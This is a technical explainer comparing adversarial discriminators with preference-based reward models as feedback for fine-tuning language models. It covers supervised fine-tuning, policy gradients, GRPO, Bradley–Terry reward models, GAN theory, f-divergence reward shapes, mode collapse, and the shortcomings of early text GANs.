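# Adversarial discriminators as a source of feedback for fine-tuning language models, compared with preference-based reward models

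## Demonstrations, comparisons and how a score trains a language model

After pretraining, a language model continues text in the style of the web pages and books it was trained on. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data until it follows instructions or answers questions the way they want. Part of this training usually has the model copy example answers. Another part uses feedback, where the model writes an answer, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

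Sometimes the scorer can be a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a set of unit tests for code. No such program exists for a letter of condolence or an explanation suited to a child, so the scorer for these has to be a second model that learns to score from data. Developers usually use a preference reward model, which they fit to people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Fitting this model and then training the language model on its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. The alternative is a discriminator, a model that learns to tell example answers from those of the model in training. Its output serves as the score. Discriminators first succeeded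 in image generation, and several research groups have applied them to large language models since 2025.

### Copying demonstrations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word: given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write it out. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

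$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, and every method of fine-tuning comes down to moving probability from some answers to others. The model undergoing this treatment is the generator.

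Supervised fine-tuning moves probability toward demonstrations, which are example answers by a person or by a stronger model. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log \pi(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that came next, given the demonstration up to that point. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the demonstrator's answers and the generator's. With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough generator, supervised fine-tuning alone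 would reproduce the demonstrator.

During supervised fine-tuning, the generator only continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, call this mismatch exposure bias and stress that it gets worse as the text grows longer. The loss also treats a harmless synonym as an error, since only the demonstration's exact token lowers it. An experiment by Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, is consistent with this. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers from GPT-5-Chat, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with a discriminator. The supervised copy's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's, but GPT-4o graded them lower.

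### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning starts from the generator's own answers. The generator writes an answer, the scorer returns a number, and the training algorithm changes the generator's parameters $\theta$ by an amount

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer $y$ more probable. $A$ is a single number for how good the answer was. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the answer becomes more likely in future if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is the policy gradient, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the generator.

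Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are similar enough that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, describes both with one formula. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from demonstrations and the weight $A$ is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the text comes from the generator and the weight comes from the score. Reinforcement learning can therefore directly lower the probability of an answer the generator often gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can do so only by raising the probability of other text. The reinforcement learning here is also on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers sampled from the current generator, so it corrects mistakes the generator still makes.

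A learned scorer is a neural network, so it can supply gradients as well as a score. In image generation, training passes these gradients back from the scorer through the picture and into the generator. They specify which pixels to brighten or darken slightly, and how to change each of the generator's parameters to do so. This doesn't work for text, because the scorer's input consists of whole tokens drawn at random from the generator's probabilities, and gradients can't pass back through the draw. Yu and colleagues note that the scorer's gradient specifies a "slight change" to the output, but the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to that change, just as there is no word one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog".

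*UniRL* (2025), a method for models that handle both images and text, works around the sampling step with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. This picks a definite token in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation of that choice in the backward pass, so the resulting gradient is approximate. Chi and colleagues take the more common approach of treating the discriminator's score as a reward. The policy gradient needs only the value of that score and does not have to pass through the sampling step. Gradients from preference-based reward models can't pass through sampling either, and the same solution works for them. The drawback is that one score for an answer of several hundred tokens does not show which tokens were responsible for it.

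The raw score is not suitable as the number $A$, because if every answer scored between 5 and 7, the update would make them all more likely. The algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of what score to expect on this prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another model to supply it, typically about as large as the generator. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a substitute that needs less compute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the generator writes a group of answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, with every token of an answer getting the same weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Chi and colleagues used groups of 8. Only score differences within a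 group affect the update, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a group whose answers all get the same score provides no training signal.

Most recipes add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the generator's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the generator maximizes

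$$R=r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

with $r$ the score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss instead of into the reward, to the same end. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for having it. It keeps the answers varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text on which the scorer trained, where its scores still mean something. And in their own experiments it did part of the work of defining the task: they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic. Settings differ widely, from a $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in the work of Chi and colleagues.

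### Learning a score from comparisons

The preference pipeline begins with people reading answers. Developers ask them to compare answers and not to grade them, because, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, while comparisons turned out to be almost as useful in synthetic tests. The next step turns these choices into a scorer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that the gap between two strengths fixes the odds of one beating the other. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the preference reward model $r$ implies

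$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons. Only the gap appears in the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the generator against it.

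InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3, made this recipe famous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. Even in this step, the supervised loss tracked quality only loosely. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes, up to 16 in all, still improved people's ratings of the answers.

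For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one reading of a prompt yielded many comparisons. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. It began as a supervised model whose final layer, which produces token probabilities, was replaced with one that outputs a single number. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which limited how accurate the reward model could be. In a test with separate groups of contractors, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by people whose data they had trained on and 70% of those made by people in a group left out of training, both close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

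In the third step, the generator answered another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human-written answers or rankings, and PPO trained it on the reward model's scores. A KL penalty kept its outputs close to the supervised model's, to limit how far it could exploit the reward model's errors. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its paid service in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had, since training this way took less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

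Developers freeze the reward model mainly for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved generator's answers. Three years earlier, Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during one training run. On one summarization dataset, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a run with a frozen reward model 71% of the time. On simpler style tasks, retraining made no difference. Each retraining requires another round of human judgments.

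### Learning a score from demonstrations

The adversarial pipeline starts from demonstrations and asks nobody to compare anything. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public chat dataset; Wiliński and colleagues worked with 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1, and in some experiments with 500. The generator then writes its own answers to the same prompts. That gives two piles of text with a known label on each item, and a classifier, the discriminator, trains to tell the piles apart. Its output $D(x,y)$ is a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is a demonstration. For a demonstration $y_d$ and a generated answer $y_g$, the standard loss is the cross-entropy

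$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\log D(x,y_d)-\log\big(1-D(x,y_g)\big).$$

A discriminator that outputs 0.9 for the demonstration and 0.2 for the generated answer has a loss of about 0.33. One that outputs 0.5 for everything, which is no better than chance, has a loss of about 1.39.

Next, the generator trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with $D$. Yu and colleagues used $D$ itself, and Wiliński and colleagues used its logarithm. Either way, an answer gets a high reward when the discriminator classifies it as a demonstration. Suppose the demonstrations tend to open with a direct reply and the generator tends to open by restating the question. The discriminator learns to detect this difference, so answers that don't restate the question score higher, and after some updates the generator has largely stopped restating it.

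At that point the discriminator is out of date. It still rewards a direct opening, which no longer distinguishes the generator's answers from the demonstrations, and it hasn't been trained to detect the differences that remain. Developers therefore sample new answers from the changed generator, retrain the discriminator on them, and repeat the process. Without this co-training, in which both models are updated, the generator continues to be rewarded for an old cue after it stops helping. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The alternation goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which proved that in an idealized setting, with models of unlimited capacity, the optimum is reached when the generator's distribution equals that of the data and a discriminator can do no better than chance.

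The two pipelines differ in their labels, but they can use the same loss. Chi and colleagues train their discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, entering the demonstration as the winner of every pair, and Wiliński and colleagues show that their pairs of demonstrations and generated answers could be used with the same loss. In InstructGPT's comparisons, the labels come from people who read and ranked the answers, and who sometimes disagreed. A discriminator's label records only who wrote the text, so it is free, always correct and doesn't require anyone to judge either answer. The reward model therefore learns which answers people chose, while the discriminator learns where an answer came from. When a generator writes something better than the demonstration, people comparing the two can choose the generated answer, but the discriminator's training data still mark the demonstration as the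 answer to prefer.

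## What each kind of score rewards

Suppose that demonstrators respond to a prompt with a short direct answer 60% of the time, an answer with a worked example 30% of the time, and an answer that begins by restating the question 10% of the time. The generator currently produces these types 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. Training with a co-trained discriminator is meant to make the generator give all three types as often as the demonstrators do. With a preference reward model, the generator ends up almost always giving the type that raters like best.

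### The best possible discriminator

Suppose 600 of 1,000 demonstrations and 200 of 1,000 generated answers are type A, and nothing else about a type A answer shows which set it came from. A discriminator's best output for a type A answer is then the share of type A answers that are demonstrations, which is 600 out of 800, or 0.75.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this in general. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that a demonstrator gives the answer $y$ to the prompt, and $\pi(y)$ for the generator's probability of giving it. With the generator fixed and equal numbers of both kinds of text, the cross-entropy loss averages to

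$$\sum_y \big[-\rho(y)\log D(y)-\pi(y)\log(1-D(y))\big].$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can set $D(y)$ separately for every answer, so it can minimize each term by itself. The derivative of a term with respect to $D$ is $-\rho/D+\pi/(1-D)$, which is zero when $\rho(1-D)=\pi D$. The term is convex in $D$, so this point is the minimum, and solving for $D$ gives

$$D^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

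Types A, B and C score 0.75, 0.60 and 0.14. The formula uses only frequencies. Type C scores low because the generator overuses it, and it would score just as low if it were the most helpful of the three.

If the generator matches the demonstrators, $\rho(y)=\pi(y)$ for every answer and the formula gives $\rho/(2\rho)=0.5$. To show that no other generator does as well, Goodfellow and colleagues put $D^*$ back into the loss and get $\log 4$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from $\rho$ and $\pi$ to their equal mixture $m=(\rho+\pi)/2$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, the best discriminator has a loss of 1.07. If the distributions matched, its loss would be $\log 4\approx1.39$, the same as that of a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every answer.

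If a discriminator outputs 0.5 for every sample, the reward is flat and gives GRPO no training signal. But a weak discriminator can output 0.5 even when the generator hasn't matched the target distribution.

The proof that training reaches the match needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change in the generator, and that each update changes the generator's probabilities directly, whereas real training changes them through a network's parameters. Finite data is also a problem. Long texts almost never repeat, so a dataset typically holds one demonstration per prompt, and a perfect discriminator on that dataset would output 1 for that exact text and 0 for everything else. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to completion on finite data leads to overfitting. Useful feedback therefore depends on a real discriminator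 grouping similar answers, much as the three types do here.

### From classifier to reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) turned the discriminator's output into a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots, each controlled by a policy that observes a state, such as the positions of the joints, and chooses an action. Behavioral cloning, one way to imitate an expert, fits the policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning. It corresponds to supervised fine-tuning and has the same weakness once the policy has made an early mistake.

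Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains a policy on that reward. Many of these algorithms are slow because each candidate reward function requires its own round of reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out at the end of this two-stage process. Their answer involves the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Apart from a bonus for randomness, the final policy is the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. The definition of "closest" depends on the penalty that the search places on reward functions. With no penalty, the match is exact, which is useless with finite data because the policy must then avoid every state missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon constructed a penalty that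 makes the distance equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate. This removes the need to solve for a reward function first. Their algorithm alternates between a small update of the discriminator and a small update of the policy, with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. (Their paper swaps the labels, so there it appears as a cost of $\log D$.)

If a language model gets one score per answer, the prompt can serve as the only state and the whole answer as the only action, so matching occupancy measures reduces to matching $\pi$ to $\rho$.

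On nine control tasks, the adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations on the Reacher task. Although the adversarial method generally saved demonstrations, it took about as many simulated trials as training the experts from the true reward.

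The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes in a footnote that the adversarial method doesn't recover the reward function, which limits its link to inverse reinforcement learning. The formula for $D^*$ implies that if training succeeds, the final discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so it can't serve as a lasting record of what the demonstrators valued.

### The shape of the reward

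Developers can use $D$, $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$, or the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ as the reward. All of these rise with $D$, so they all rank A above B above C in the example, but the sizes of the gaps differ. With $-\log(1-D)$, A's lead over B is 38% of its lead over C, and with $\log D$ it is only 13%. Training on $\log D$ therefore mainly discourages C and does relatively little to favor A over B.

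Goodfellow and colleagues preferred $\log D$ because $-\log(1-D)$ is almost flat when $D$ is near zero, as it is early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes generated samples. Going from $D=0.001$ to $D=0.01$ raises $-\log(1-D)$ by only 0.009, but raises $\log D$ by 2.3. This matters less in GRPO, which enlarges small differences by dividing by the standard deviation, though some versions skip that step.

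The shape of the function $g$ applied to the discriminator's score $D$ also determines which measure of mismatch training reduces. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for VARL, a method that multiplies a verifier's verdict of 0 or 1 by $g(D)$. Its first proposition shows that the expected reward is the share of answers that pass the verifier times the average of $g(D)$ over those answers. Its second shows that, if the discriminator is optimal, this average is an f-divergence, up to sign and a constant. An f-divergence is a measure of mismatch built from the ratio of two probabilities, such as KL or Jensen–Shannon.

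In practice, the average of $g(D)$ should be positive, because if it is negative, passing the verifier more often lowers the total reward. $g(D)$ should also be bounded above and below, because a few huge rewards make the updates noisy. The log-odds meet neither requirement. Of the four functions that Damani and colleagues compare, only plain $D$ meets both.

That analysis assumes that the discriminator adjusts whenever the generator changes, but its scores stay fixed during a generator update. This can change which divergence the update reduces. For example, when $g(D)=D$ and the discriminator is optimal, the expected reward is $\sum_y \frac{\rho(y)\pi(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$. Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $\rho^2/(\rho+\pi)^2$, which equals $D^2$. Following the gradient of the expected reward would therefore require $D^2$ as the reward, but training uses $D$.

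*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single policy-gradient update with reward $-f'(\pi/\rho)$ reduces the divergence between $\pi$ and $\rho$ defined by the convex function $f$. KL divergence from the generator to the demonstrators has $f(t)=t\log t$, so the reward is $\log(\rho/\pi)-1$. With an optimal discriminator, $\rho/\pi=D/(1-D)$, so this reward is the log-odds apart from a constant. Applying the theorem to each reward shape gives the last column of the table below. The fourth column follows Damani and colleagues, except for the $\log D$ entry, which their comparison leaves out and which comes from the same calculation.

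| Reward | Value for A, B, C | Range | Mismatch in the expected reward if $D$ adjusts | Mismatch that one update reduces with $D$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.75, 0.60, 0.14 | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\parallel m)$ |
| $\log D$ | −0.29, −0.51, −1.95 | no lower limit | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel m)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(m\parallel\rho)$ |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.39, 0.92, 0.15 | no upper limit | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel m)$ | Jensen–Shannon |
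| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | 1.10, 0.41, −1.79 | no limits | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\rho)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\rho)$ |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 1.73, 1.22, 0.41 | no upper limit | squared Hellinger | squared Hellinger |

The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is $\sum_y(\rho-\pi)^2/(\rho+\pi)$, and the squared Hellinger distance is $1-\sum_y\sqrt{\rho\pi}$. Every entry in the last two columns is zero when $\pi=\rho$ and positive otherwise. In theory, then, the goal is the same for every reward, but the choice of reward affects how training gets there and what compromise it reaches when the generator can't reproduce the demonstrators exactly. Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that none was best on every task. Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance between matching the target and keeping the outputs varied. Their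 targets were distributions whose probabilities they could compute up to a constant, so the result applies to a learned discriminator only to the extent that its estimates are accurate.

### The optimum under a preference reward model

A discriminator's score for an answer falls as the generator gives that answer more often, provided the discriminator is kept up to date with the generator's output, whereas a preference reward model's score depends on the answer alone. Suppose raters prefer answer B to answer A in 80% of comparisons, and A to answer C in 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference rate corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.386$ between two scores. Only the gaps matter, so setting A's score to 0 puts B at 1.386 and C at −1.386.

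If the generator maximizes its expected score, it does best by answering B every time. If several answers tie for the highest score, the objective gives no reason to choose one mixture of them over another, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

A KL penalty changes the optimum. Write $J(\pi)$ for the penalized reward averaged over the generator's answers, which is the expected score minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

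$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)\big]$. $Z$ doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used training method that solves the formula for $\pi^*$ to get the reward and fits the generator directly to the comparisons.

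In the example, let the reference be the initial generator and let $\beta=0.5$. The factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are then 1 for A, 16 for B and 1/16 for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.2, 3.2 and 0.0375. Dividing by the total gives an optimum of about 0.06 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.01 for C. With a stronger penalty of $\beta=1$, the optimum would be 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13.

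This calculation doesn't use the frequencies in the demonstrations. Demonstrators gave A twice as often as B, but raters preferred B, so B comes to dominate the model's output. Training the model to match the demonstrations would instead lead it to give A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, including the answers that raters like least.

Which outcome is better depends on the task. Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of people believe. Developers may want a model to know about it, but they don't want the model to assert it in half of its answers, as a perfect imitator of people would. But when users ask for a story or a name, giving everyone the single most popular answer would be a failure, and the generator should also learn the spread of the demonstrations.

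The formula also shows that the penalty may not prevent mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few types of answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the generator can't collapse. But that probability can be very small. With $\beta=0.04$, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, A would be about $10^{15}$ times less likely than B in the example, so in practice the generator would never produce it.

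### Freezing the discriminator

Suppose developers stop updating the discriminator and keep its scores of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.14. The scores are then fixed for each answer type, like those of a preference reward model, and the generator maximizes its score by always giving type A. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.04$, the optimum is about 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B. The demonstrators gave A 60% of the time, so training moves the generator past the point where it matches them.

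Retraining the discriminator reverses the pressure. If the generator now produces types A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.40 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.83 for C. Type C, which scored lowest before, now scores highest because it has become rarer in the generator's output than in the demonstrations. Retraining is therefore what turns a score for individual answers into a target for the whole distribution. However, the probabilities can swing back and forth without settling if the updates are too large or the discriminator lags behind the generator.

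The formula for $\pi^*$ implies one exception. If the reward is the log-odds, $\beta$ is exactly 1, and the reference model is the generator that the discriminator trained against, then the optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\rho/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\rho$, so a frozen discriminator would lead to a perfect match. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the same relation to connect inverse reinforcement learning to language models. It looks for a reward whose penalized optimum makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, and shows that the way to improve this reward is to raise it on demonstrations and lower it on the generator's answers. The paper takes this approach because a reasoning model can reach the same answer through a vast number of reasoning texts, so calculating the answer's total probability takes too much computation for ordinary supervised training.

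This exception depends on the value of $\beta$, though. With the same log-odds and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum is 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, which again gives A too much probability. The exception also requires the discriminator to be accurate on answers that become common only later in training, after it has stopped learning.

### Whether maximizing expected reward causes collapse

So far, the generator has concentrated on one type because that type scored highest. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse doesn't require a single best answer. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no sampling noise. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

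$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j,$$

where $a$ is an outcome's reward minus the current average. The probabilities on the right produce a feedback loop. Suppose that A and B both earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and that the generator gives them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B have the same advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is $0.15-0.10=0.05$, and A pulls further ahead of B even though the two are equally good. A's lead makes its next updates larger still.

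Sinha and colleagues conclude that this makes collapse inevitable, but their equation supports the slightly narrower claim that the loop runs only while some worse outcome remains, and slows as that outcome disappears. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change.

Their proposed fix divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the GRPO group. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that have many valid solutions. Compared with ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, the fix raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% on one kind of puzzle, from 32% to 90% on another, and from 10% to 61% on a third.

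Researchers disagree about how far a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse. Sinha and colleagues describe it as only opposing the pressure toward collapse and needing careful tuning. Dymetman's analysis gives it a larger role because the penalty changes the optimum itself, so two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If A and B tie, an exact optimizer would therefore preserve their original proportions for any $\beta$ above zero, however small.

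But Dymetman also explains that a real generator usually can't represent the ideal distribution. Training therefore has to choose among imperfect approximations, and a small $\beta$ favors correctness over variety. In his example, three of five possible answers are correct. One generator spreads its answers almost ideally and is correct 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once $\beta$ is small enough, the objective ranks the second generator higher. A larger $\beta$ has its own drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but lowers accuracy on the training data.

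Sinha and colleagues propose dividing a reward by the outcome's current probability, which is close to what a co-trained discriminator already does. The odds of an optimal discriminator, $D/(1-D)=\rho/\pi$, are the demonstrators' probability of an answer divided by the generator's, so in both cases an answer earns less as it becomes more common. Sinha and colleagues' method leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards, whereas a discriminator trains the generator to match the demonstrators' frequencies. The discriminator can therefore restore only the variety that the demonstrations contain.

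## Why early adversarial text generators fell short

Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups trained text generators against discriminators. These systems were called text GANs, after the generative adversarial networks that had succeeded with images. Most were small networks that started from random weights. In careful comparisons, adversarial training usually performed worse than ordinary likelihood training, a simpler method that works like supervised fine-tuning.

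### SeqGAN

Yu and colleagues published SeqGAN in 2016. Its generator was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Its discriminator, a convolutional network, detected characteristic runs of neighboring tokens and could score only finished sentences. The generator first trained to maximize the likelihood of real sentences, and the discriminator then trained to distinguish real sentences from generated ones. Training then alternated between the two, and the generator's reward was $D$, the discriminator's probability that a sentence was real.

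To credit individual tokens, Yu and colleagues estimated the worth of a partial sentence by having the generator complete it $N$ times at random and averaging the scores of the completions:

$$Q(y_{1:t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(y^{(n)}\big),$$

where every $y^{(n)}$ begins with the same first $t$ tokens. If completions of "the cat sat on" average 0.6 and completions of "the cat sat of" average 0.2, the word "on" gets three times the reward of "of". This is expensive. With ten completions at each position, a 20-token sentence requires 190 extra sentences, all of which the discriminator has to score. Newer methods mostly skip this step. Chi and colleagues' method and the one that Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* both use GRPO with one score for each whole answer.

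SeqGAN's main test used artificial data. A separate LSTM with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. The oracle's probabilities are known exactly, so Yu and colleagues could score the generator's sequences by their average negative log-probability under the oracle, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, likelihood training 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 poems was by a person. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to a person, compared with 42% of those from likelihood training and 60% of the real ones.

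### A weak training signal

Even with sampled completions, SeqGAN's reward was noisy. A good word got a low estimate if the random completions after it happened to be bad, and only many samples could average this out. The update also used the discriminator's raw probability $D$ without subtracting a baseline, which added to the noise. The discriminator kept changing too, so the same sentence could get different rewards a few updates apart.

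Starting from random weights made this worse. An untrained generator produces strings of unrelated words, which a discriminator detects with near certainty. Yu and colleagues cut the generator's likelihood training to 20 epochs (passes through the data), far too few for it to converge. Almost every token then received the same low reward, and adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically. They concluded that the generator needed sufficient likelihood training first.

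Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found that other systems also depended on likelihood training. Most of the text GANs they tested that sample discrete tokens, as SeqGAN does, did barely better than chance without likelihood training first. They tuned each system over 100 trials, then retrained the best version seven times because results varied a lot with the random starting point. By their main measure, the best results came from the lowest generator learning rate, which left the likelihood-trained model almost unchanged.

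Semeniuta and colleagues also called a single score per sentence "overly coarse feedback", but their results only partly support this explanation. They compared three versions of SeqGAN, which used one score per sentence, a score at every token, or sampled completions. The single-score version came closest to the real data on their main measure. Human raters gave it 3.49 out of 5, against 3.27 for the per-token version and 2.78 for the version with completions. All three generators had already gone through likelihood training, so finer feedback may matter more for a generator without it.

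### Measuring quality and diversity together

A more basic problem was that SeqGAN's scores didn't penalize repetition. A generator that produces the same highly probable sequence every time gets an excellent score from the oracle. BLEU, the usual measure on real text, has the same weakness. It counts how many of a sentence's short word sequences also appear in reference texts, so one good sentence repeated a thousand times scores perfectly. The poetry experts judged poems one at a time, which can't reveal repetition across poems either.

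Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* how much this had distorted the comparison with likelihood training. They used the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which anyone can change after training. The program divides the network's raw token scores by $\alpha$ before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A lower temperature makes the text less error-prone but more repetitive.

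On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and LeakGAN, a successor whose generator could use the discriminator's internal features, scored 7.04. Caccia and colleagues' likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, better than either GAN, and at 0.001 it scored 4.58, though it then produced practically the same sequence every time. A GAN could therefore score better on this test just by producing less varied text. Caccia and colleagues found that the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its variety, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The discriminators did not prevent this, although in theory a discriminator trained alongside the generator should.

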